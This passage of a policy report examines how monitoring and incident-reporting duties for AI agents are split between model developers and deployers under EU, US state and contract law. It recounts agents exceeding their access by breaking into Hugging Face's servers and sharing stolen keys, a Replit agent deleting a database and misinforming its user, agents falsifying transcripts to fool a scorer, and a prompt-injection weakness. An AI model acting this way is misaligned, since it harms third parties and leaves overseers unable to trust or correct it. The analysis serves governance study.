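Replit ran its agent on models that other companies had trained, so Replit was the deployer and Lemkin was the user. Lemkin noticed the failure at once and reported it publicly, and Replit responded quickly. The remedy was sensible, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, but it protected only Replit's customers. If the model tended to ignore instructions to leave things alone, every other product built on it still had the same problem. Hospitals in the 1980s likewise often dealt with problems in their own machines without warning anyone else.

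### A report that nobody had to act on

Handoffs can also fail in disputes over prompt injection. Hidden instructions are an attack rather than misbehaviour by the agent, but they raise the same question of who has to fix what.

In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro described a weakness in a sample program that Anthropic had published for connecting agents to a common type of database. An attacker could use the weakness to store instructions that an agent would later read and might obey. Trend Micro had informed Anthropic, which did not plan a fix because it had already archived the program and no longer maintained it. By then, people had copied the program more than 5,000 times.

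The information in this case reached the right company promptly. Anthropic's position was also defensible, since it had offered the program as an example, not a finished product. But the people running copies had to find and fix the weakness themselves, and Anthropic had no list of who they were. A developer that releases a model's weights for download has much the same problem when someone finds a fault in the model.

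### Why so little is public

None of these cases involving separate firms has records as detailed as the documents tabled in Canberra, which show the date and wording of each message. Similar failures between other developers and deployers may still be common, because the incidents that became public in 2026 did so through circumstances that an ordinary business would rarely share.

The first is that the developers were searching their own runs. They had the full transcripts, knew what the agent was supposed to be doing and needed nobody's permission to look. With customers' traffic, a developer often doesn't know what the agent is supposed to be doing, and its contracts or privacy promises may limit what it can look at. As of February 2026, Anthropic was not monitoring outside customers' agents for sabotage, so a search like OpenAI's would have had fewer flagged cases to start from.

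These failures also became public partly because the victims were outsiders with a reason to speak. Hugging Face announced its breach because it had been the target of an attack. The Australian documents are public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and a minister had to answer in parliament. If the wholesaler's agent pays the wrong supplier, the loss falls on the wholesaler, which can ask the bank to reverse the payment and then tighten the rule itself. Any emails it exchanges with the developer will stay private unless one of them sues. Much of the evidence about the Therac-25 radiation machine came out through lawsuits.

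Many deployers will also not suspect that the model is at fault. A deleted database or a wrong payment can have several causes, including a badly written instruction, a faulty tool or too much access, and the deployer controls most of these. A business that finds one plausible cause in its own setup has little reason to keep looking. It may also prefer not to tell its customers that it let an agent act on their data.

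Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, though governments have begun to propose rules that would. For now, most of the evidence comes from developers' own disclosures, which are mainly about tests. These disclosures don't show that agents misbehave mostly in laboratories.

### Familiar failures

Most of these failures would be familiar to someone who had investigated hospitals and device manufacturers.

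| Failure seen with medical devices | Similar case with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody recognised the device as the cause | On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the breach as a customer, unaware that its own agents had done it |
| Someone had a suspicion but it went no further | OpenAI's responders found the message board in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it |
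| The report was late or incomplete | OpenAI kept the Medicare finding for 29 days while it finished investigating |
| The manufacturer knew but did not tell others | Google told the public about Gemini's breaches only when a newspaper asked |
| The recipient had the report but could not find it | OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for 35 and a half hours |

The unread email resembles the duodenoscope reports that the FDA received and then could not find in its own database. But the FDA expected such reports and had staff to read them, while Services Australia had no relationship with OpenAI's research team and no reason to expect a message from it. A pump manufacturer has a list of the hospitals that bought its pumps, and the patient is usually in the same building as the staff who must report the injury. By contrast, an agent with internet access can harm an organisation that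 neither the developer nor the deployer has ever dealt with. Whoever discovers the harm must work out whom to tell, then persuade a stranger to take the message seriously.

### What is new with agents

Speed is a larger difference. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers within 13 hours of running their first commands on a single machine there. The deadlines in US device law run to days or weeks, which suits a fault that injures one patient at a time. In an attack like this, even a same-day report could have come too late to prevent most of the damage. According to Singh, OpenAI later tried its newer monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, on this incident. The monitor would have raised an alarm over a day before the agents broke in, but OpenAI was not running it during the agents' original tests. With that warning, OpenAI's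 staff could have stopped the agents without waiting for Hugging Face to notice anything.

Unlike infusion pumps in different rooms, agents can share what they learn, so one agent's failure can spread to others. OpenAI's agents posted stolen keys and working attack methods for others to use, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. The earlier calculation for 500 deployers assumed independent faults. That may be reasonable for separate businesses, but not for hundreds of agents that one company runs on shared systems, where a single unreported discovery can lead to hundreds of incidents over a weekend.

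The most troubling difference between agents and medical devices is that an agent can give a false account of its own actions. Device manufacturers have given false accounts, as when AECL told hospitals that no other Therac-25 accidents had occurred, but their machines could not. Replit's agent misinformed Lemkin about whether he could recover his data, perhaps by mistake. OpenAI's agents deliberately worked out how to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

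All the observed falsification was small in scale, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. But a developer or deployer would also use the transcript to reconstruct an incident, and a false entry would mislead them whatever the agent's reason for making it. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed its instructions and close the case before anyone else heard about it.

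The agents rarely tried to alter their written reasoning, and they often discussed the deception openly in it. A developer that has the full reasoning can compare it with the recorded commands, although Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5 shows that reasoning can also mislead. A deployer that receives only a summary has less to compare, but it does have records that the agent did not write and, if the agent's access is properly limited, cannot change. The wholesaler, for example, can check the agent's payment log against the bank's statement.

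## What do current laws and contracts require of each side?

If the wholesaler or the developer discovers that the wholesaler's invoice agent has been splitting payments, it generally has no legal duty to tell the other. The laws passed so far deal with much more serious harm, or with AI systems with more sensitive uses.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the closest counterpart to the US device rules, divides duties between the "provider" and the "deployer" of an AI system. The deployer, much as in the examples so far, is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An accounting-software firm that builds an agent on another company's model is the provider of that agent, and the Act has separate rules for the company that trained the model.

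### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education or the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the legal text, the deployer of such a system must do three things:

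- Monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider.
- Suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.
- Tell the provider immediately when it has identified a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

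Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on reporting serious incidents.

This duty is in some ways stricter than the American duty on hospitals, because the deployer must act immediately and always tell the authorities. But the threshold is arguably higher, because the deployer must have "identified" a serious incident, whereas reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a hospital's duty. A deployer that waited for proof, as several hospitals did with duodenoscopes, could argue that it had not yet identified an incident.

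Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, criticises the rule that deployers must report to the provider first, and proposes that they report to the provider and the authorities at the same time. If a deployer is careful, the rule may delay its report to the authorities by only a few minutes. The order matters more if the deployer waits for the provider's reply, because the provider may persuade the deployer that the system was not at fault, as AECL did with hospitals that used its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

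If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer instead. The Commission's draft guidance would give the provider 24 hours to answer, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The deployer could then be responsible for investigating a system it did not build.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on how it performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 72* describes this as data that deployers "may" provide or that the provider may collect from other sources. A provider whose customers send it little information would therefore have to monitor the system some other way.

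Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first.

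The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause. This is a sensible precaution with agents, since a developer could otherwise erase the best evidence of a fault by quickly retraining the model.

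The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but it is unclear which deployers this covers. It may mean only those that have to report in the provider's place. If it covers other deployers too, a provider could miss the deadline before its customer told it about the incident.

### Which dates apply?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delayed technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

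| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 72 and 73, on the provider's monitoring and reports | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26, on deployers, and the rules that define high-risk systems, for the eight sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The provider's reporting duty has therefore started before the rules that determine which systems it covers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, gives the same dates. Formally, providers must already report serious incidents, but it is unclear whom this binds in practice. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August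 2030 regardless. An agent sold today to screen job applicants thus seems to be outside the reporting duty now, and may stay outside it.

Whether an agent keeps the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A business can replace the model inside an agent several times a year without changing anything else. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, few agents will keep the exemption for long.

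### What the model's developer must do

Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, the strictest of which apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, how autonomously a model can work or use tools may help decide whether it belongs in that group. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

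The details are in the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

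Because developers depend on others for information, the Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as the press and research papers, and to give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear channel for reporting them. However, the Code can't require a deployer to use that channel.

### The invoice agent under the Act

Suppose the wholesaler is in the EU. It built its agent on a developer's model and put it into service under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer of the system. The developer is the provider of the model only.

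The agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the eight sensitive areas. The Act places no obligations on minimal-risk systems. When the European Commission first proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the agent split the $14,000 payment, neither Article 26 nor Article 73 would apply. The model's developer would have no duty to report the split either, because a wrong payment of that size is not a serious incident.

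Now suppose the wholesaler also uses the agent to sort job applications, and the agent rejects qualified people because of their ethnic origin. Employment is a sensitive area and the discrimination would breach fundamental rights, so after December 2027 this would be a serious incident at a high-risk system. Who hears about it depends on who built the agent:

| Who built the agent | Provider of the system | Reports the Act requires |
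|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler, on a developer's model | The wholesaler | The wholesaler reports to the national authority |
| A software firm, on a developer's model | The software firm | The wholesaler tells the firm and then the authority; the firm also reports to the authority |
| The developer, as a finished product | The developer | The wholesaler tells the developer and then the authorities; the developer reports to the AI Office |

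The last row is the only one in which Article 26 requires notice of a serious incident to go to the company that can retrain the model. In the first row, the wholesaler must notify itself. The developer might still find out indirectly, because national authorities must inform the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission could then ask the developer about it.

A contract could provide a more direct route for reporting failures. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made a breach of this rule punishable by a fine. The parties could use the agreement to require each other to report failures promptly, but the Act does not require this, and a wholesaler has little power to change a large developer's standard terms.

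The developer may also be able to avoid responsibility for sensitive uses of a finished, general-purpose agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 that treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer is not enough if the other material suggests such uses are feasible. If the exclusion is genuine and a customer still uses the agent for a high-risk purpose such as hiring, the customer becomes the provider.

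The original provider must then normally help the new one, including by explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion can therefore keep the developer's product out of the high-risk category and relieve the developer of the duty to share what it knows. The customer would take on the provider's obligations while having the least information about the model.

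Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes assumptions that don't fit agents well, such as that risks are stable and roles are clearly separate. A model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises when someone combines the model with particular tools, while the system's provider relies on the developer for information about the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that some high-risk agents can't currently comply at all. Both criticisms concern agents that the Act regulates, but the larger problem for monitoring ordinary business agents is that the Act mostly doesn't regulate them.

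### California and New York

The two main American state laws put the reporting duty on developers and set the threshold even higher. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large developers of frontier models |
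| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
| Duty on deployers | None | None |

California's duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
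- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

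The last item does not require an injury, so it comes closest to requiring reports of misbehaviour itself. But it covers only deception against the developer. If an agent falsified its log to mislead the wholesaler, the developer would not have to report the incident on that ground, even if it knew about it.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Deployers can use this channel but are not required to, so the businesses most likely to notice a problem can keep it to themselves, as American hospitals could in the 1980s.

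### The power to stop

Neither state law gives officials the power to halt an agent. Perez finds that American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and that Congress has not enacted a federal system for stopping AI. A bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. Perez argues that the idea of a switch obscures the harder questions of who may stop which part of a system, on what evidence, and who is responsible if a stop comes too late or is a mistake.

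When a developer withdraws a model, deployers can lose agents that are working properly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A deployer with an agent on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks. By contrast, when a deployer suspends a risky system, as the AI Act requires, only that business is affected, but the same fault would remain elsewhere.

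Perez also examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart. This omission is serious when an agent's parts belong to several firms. If the wholesaler cancels a password but a copy of the agent is still running on a host's machines, the agent may try another way in.

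Rules on reporting are scarce in other countries too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 entries on serious incidents. Of these, 27 record a rule or recommendation, and the other 78 record that none existed. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions on AI governance concerned incident reporting. The survey appeared in August 2026, a month before Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach.

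### What the contracts add

Where no law requires it, the developer's terms of service could still require the developer and the deployer to warn each other. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 required little such warning.

Both companies left it to customers to check the model's output and decide where a human should review it. Neither specified how a customer should monitor an agent, for example by keeping a log or flagging unusual payments. Anthropic's usage policy required review by a qualified person for some sensitive uses, including legal and financial advice, but from September 2025 the requirement applied only where the output reached consumers. The wholesaler's payments to other businesses would not have been covered.

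The developers kept broader rights for themselves. OpenAI could use customers' content to enforce its policies, and by default it kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's customers had to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about whether they were following its usage policy. Both companies could suspend a customer that broke the rules.

The duties to notify were narrower. OpenAI's customers had to tell it promptly about unauthorised use of their accounts, and Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to notify a customer of a suspension. Neither clause required the wholesaler to report an agent that had split a payment, or the developer to warn the wholesaler that other customers' agents were splitting payments. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

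European data protection law requires one kind of warning between the two sides. If a company that processes personal data for a customer discovers a breach, it must tell the customer without undue delay. The customer then usually has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority. If the invoice agent emailed an employee's payslip to a supplier, this could count as a breach even though no attacker was involved. But the wholesaler would probably discover it first, and those rules wouldn't require it to tell the model's developer.

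### What happened in 480 earlier incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared past failures with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and other cases that did not fit, leaving 480 incidents. A program then searched the reports for signs that someone had followed each provision. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

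| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident, as in Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents where they considered it applicable |
| Withdrawal or suspension, as in NIST's framework | Some evidence in 57.5% |
| Data protection safeguards, as in the GDPR | Too little information to judge in 92.2% of 219 applicable incidents |

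These figures can't show how often anyone broke the AI Act, although Mumtaz and colleagues call the missing evidence "non-compliance". Articles 72 and 73 did not apply to any of the incidents when the study came out in May 2026. A company may also have monitored its system or reported privately to a regulator without a journalist mentioning it.

Of the 480 incidents Mumtaz and colleagues studied, internal monitoring found only 24. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the rest to light. Among those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the test for Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues take this difference as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance.

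The comparison is partly circular, because the test for Article 72 included how an incident was detected, so a company that found its own problem had already met part of it. The gap under NIST's framework was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that firms with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses many problems that companies fixed quietly.

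Outsiders found 95% of the incidents in the study, but their share of all AI failures is therefore likely lower. The figure still suggests that laws should give affected third parties somewhere to report. The study does not compare monitoring by developers with monitoring by deployers, so it can't show which should have caught the problems.

Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 AI incidents, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of economic and informational harm usually lacked something legal or institutional, such as the authority to act, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. If that is right, a legal duty to suspend a misbehaving agent will achieve little unless someone has first built a way to do it.

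### The gaps that remain

The most common failures are too minor to trigger any of the reporting duties described here. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A similar fault in an agent with a larger budget could be expensive. Unlike the American rules for device manufacturers, Article 73 of the AI Act also excludes near misses, because the Act's definition covers only incidents that led to one of the listed harms.

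None of these laws clearly requires the developer to tell all its customers promptly about a newly discovered fault in a model. The AI Act comes closest. It requires the provider of a high-risk system that no longer meets the requirements to correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers, but this duty too starts only in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its documentation up to date for firms that build on the model. Without a warning, though, the wholesaler may miss the change if it last read the documentation when it set up the agent.

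An affected third party may not be told about an incident. Article 73 and the two state laws require reports to public authorities, but not to an organisation whose server an agent has entered. Data protection law can require a warning to people whose personal data has leaked, but it would not have helped Services Australia, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen personal data.

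Logs may also be deleted before anyone looks for evidence in them. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then, and a developer that kept ordinary customer traffic for 30 days would have deleted its copy months earlier.

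## Should the main duty fall on the developer, on the deployer or on both?

Current law leaves the companies involved to deal with most failures of ordinary business agents, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would have to pay.

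Liability determines who pays after an agent has done harm, whereas a monitoring duty requires someone to watch the agent before then. The two are connected, because liability can encourage precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a direct financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before release. But the party that ought to pay isn't always the one best placed to watch. For example, a developer might owe the wholesaler compensation for a bad payment that only the wholesaler's clerk could have recognised as bad.

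The four main options for dividing monitoring duties are to have the deployer lead, have the developer lead, make exactly one party accountable for each activity, and deliberately give both parties overlapping duties.

### The case for the deployer

The deployer decides what an agent may do and knows its purpose. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the US government that regulators should focus on operators because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, quoted this comment in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) and agreed that the context of use matters and that nobody can identify every risk before deployment.

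Many respondents to NIST's request about agents took a similar view. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. Boston Consulting Group wrote that the security question has shifted from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to execute, and the deployer usually grants that permission. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint. Only the customer knows that such a renewal needs a director's approval.

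Courts may look to the deployer first as well. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused to give him the discount, and a Canadian court held the airline responsible.

But deployers are not well placed to notice faults in the model, even though they control the agent's permissions. In the earlier example of 120 faults spread over 500 deployers, only about one deployer in five would see any fault in a year, and none could retrain the model. Small businesses may also lack the staff and tools for monitoring. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several organisations called continuous monitoring essential but found the standards for it underdeveloped. A law that put the main duty on deployers now would require thousands of businesses to do something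 that specialists have not yet agreed how to do.

### What Anthropic's filing assigns

Anthropic made the best-known technical argument on this side when it told NIST that the harness and the execution environment, more than the model, determine what happens when an agent fails. Anthropic did not claim that deployers should therefore have the main duty to monitor.

After describing several kinds of attack, Anthropic wrote that model developers "have work to do on robustness" and that deployers can draw on established practices, such as watching for anomalous behaviour and keeping audit logs. How much of this a deployer needs depends on what its agent can reach. These precautions are mainly against attackers. For agents that do harm without an attacker, Anthropic asked NIST to develop a shared vocabulary and said that developers should build agents that recognise risky actions as they work,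 but it did not say who should be watching if the agents fail to recognise them.

The argument is also more about limiting damage than detecting errors. If the wholesaler restricts payments to approved suppliers' accounts, a confused agent can lose less money, but nobody learns that the agent is confused unless someone reads the record of failed payments. In some products the developer also supplies the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, so by its own reasoning more of the duty there would fall on Anthropic.

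The Frontier Model Forum (2026) replied to NIST on the same day. It listed unsafe configuration, such as running an agent without robust authentication, among its four main concerns, and this seems to be the customer's fault. But it also wrote that both the model and the harness present risks that traditional security methods don't cover, and it didn't assign monitoring to anyone either.

Anthropic's filing contains some evidence that users can supervise agents well. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They have moved from checking each step to watching the run. This works for a programmer at a screen, but it doesn't help the wholesaler when its agent pays an invoice on a Friday evening after everyone has gone home.

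### The case for the developer

The developer can see traffic from many customers and is the only party that can change the model everywhere. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, adds that developers are generally best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and that they can spread the cost over all their customers through prices. Outsiders also find it hard to detect or repair defects in such complex systems.

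The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that the companies best able to prevent harm face the least accountability. It says that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. In a second model bill, it argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. This is a reason for developers to preserve monitoring evidence as well as review it.

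Some lawyers would hold developers strictly liable, meaning developers would have to compensate the people their AI injures, whatever precautions they took. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger, which carry strict liability because the law considers them abnormally dangerous. The comparison suits an agent that breaks into other companies' servers much better than one that pays an invoice in two parts.

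US law doesn't clearly go that far. Stanciuc reports that Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The main US law against hacking, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that gaps remain, especially for model developers. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that under the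 draft, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

Herbosch himself thinks developers should not answer for everything. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, it makes little sense to blame only the developer. He would hold users more accountable the better they can understand the risk. He also worries that too much liability would discourage companies from releasing useful but imperfect tools. Another objection is practical and applies more to monitoring than to liability. A developer that reads every payment order still can't tell which ones the wholesaler agreed with its suppliers.

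### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider", and argue that the law should put the duty on that party. Courts use a related idea to judge negligence. Under the Learned Hand test, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size).

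Herbosch concludes that the least cost avoider is generally the developer. Whether this holds for a particular fault depends on which precautions are available. Take the 500 deployers again, with their 120 faults a year, and suppose that each fault costs the deployer $5,000. The total loss is 120 × $5,000 = $600,000 a year, or $1,200 for the average deployer. Suppose also that any one of these measures would stop every fault (all the prices are invented):

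| Measure | Who takes it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain and retest the model | The developer | $300,000 |
| Have a clerk check every payment | Each deployer | 500 × $2,000 = $1,000,000 |
| Block a second payment to the same supplier on the same day | Each deployer | 500 × $200 = $100,000 |

If the clerk is the deployers' only option, the developer is clearly the right choice. It makes no sense for a deployer to spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,200, while the developer's work would cost half of what it saved. But if a simple software rule is enough, the deployers can prevent the harm for a third of the developer's price. The clerk could also be worth the money if the fault can occur at only ten deployers, since each would pay $2,000 for the checks and would lose $60,000 a year without them.

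However, deployers will write the software rule only if they know they need it, and in the evenly spread case 393 of the 500 have not seen a fault. The cheapest solution therefore depends on the developer finding the pattern and warning the deployers. US product liability law already includes a duty to warn. Herbosch considers this duty valuable but concedes that complex systems make it hard to write a warning that fully conveys the risks.

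The argument from cost supports dividing the monitoring, with the developer finding and repairing faults that many customers share and the deployer setting cheap limits that fit its own business.

### One accountable party for each activity

Cloud computing companies have long divided security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. If a business rents only servers, the cloud provider secures the hardware and the network, and the business secures the software it runs on them. If the business subscribes to a finished application, the provider does nearly all the technical work, but the business still decides who may use the application and what data goes into it. The division depends on the type of service, and both sides can look it up.

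CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extends this model to AI. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group within the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the framework on 26 May. The central principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Others may do the work or support it, but one party answers for it. CoSAI sorts the activities into five layers:

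1. Business and usage: the policies, staff training and legal compliance of the organisation using the AI.
2. Information: the data that the system may read, keep or pass on.
3. Application: the product or agent around the model, including its tools.
4. Platform: the services and machines that run the model.
5. Model provider: the training, testing and documentation of the model.

In an example from CoSAI, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a company's chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the barriers between customers that limit the damage. The application developer should have filtered the input and kept the chatbot away from the data. The company using the chatbot should have classified the data, decided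 what the chatbot could reach and prepared a response plan. CoSAI expects that without this division of duties, the model provider would blame the configuration, the cloud provider its customer and the application developer the model.

This improves on a general argument about fault, because several parties may each have something to repair. But none of the four is specifically responsible for noticing the leak. CoSAI asks "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?" only in an appendix, as part of a sample prompt that readers can give to an AI system together with the framework.

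Watching a running agent has no entry of its own in CoSAI's tables of responsibilities. The closest activities are these:

| Activity | Accountable party | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring how employees use outside AI tools | The organisation using the AI | AI and cloud providers give support |
| Safety systems in the application | The application developer | The organisation does part of the work |
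| Safety and security systems for the model | The model provider | The organisation has no part |
| Rules for when people override an agent | The organisation using the AI | The application developer builds the override |

CoSAI tells organisations to monitor their agents' use of tools and lists what the logs should contain, including tool calls, the agent's reasoning where available, and attempts to cross a boundary. It requires the supplier of the agent platform to provide the means of monitoring and the application developer to configure them. It doesn't say who has to read the results.

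CoSAI's framework only partly fits misbehaviour without an attacker. CoSAI cites the Air Canada case, in which nobody had tricked the chatbot, and its rules on accountability for an agent's behaviour apply whatever the cause. But it also asks people to work out which layer's controls failed after a failure. If an agent without email access passes on a message through a calendar invite, every control may have worked as intended, and that question would then have no answer.

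CoSAI also departs from its own principle as agents become more independent. It grades them from L0 agents, which only provide information, to L5 agents, which make decisions across different areas that people review afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is accountable. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or actively supervise, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform have "shared accountability", so two parties are accountable for the agents that people watch least.

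Suppose the wholesaler had bought its invoice agent from a software firm that built it on another company's agent platform. Payments above $10,000 need approval, which corresponds to L2, so the software firm would be accountable. Smaller payments go through unless something looks wrong, which corresponds to L4, so the software firm and the platform company would share accountability. When the agent split a $14,000 invoice into two smaller payments, it would also have made the platform company share accountability for them. CoSAI asks organisations to give each agent a single level, which avoids this problem, but that level will be wrong for some of the agent's work.

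Holding the right party to account also requires records. Srinivasan (2026), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that a deployer may not know which other agents its agent has called on. If the invoice agent asks a haulier's agent whether the goods arrived, and that agent asks a warehouse's agent, any of the three could have introduced the mistake. Most such systems don't record what passed between the agents at each step, so a court would have no basis for dividing the fault.

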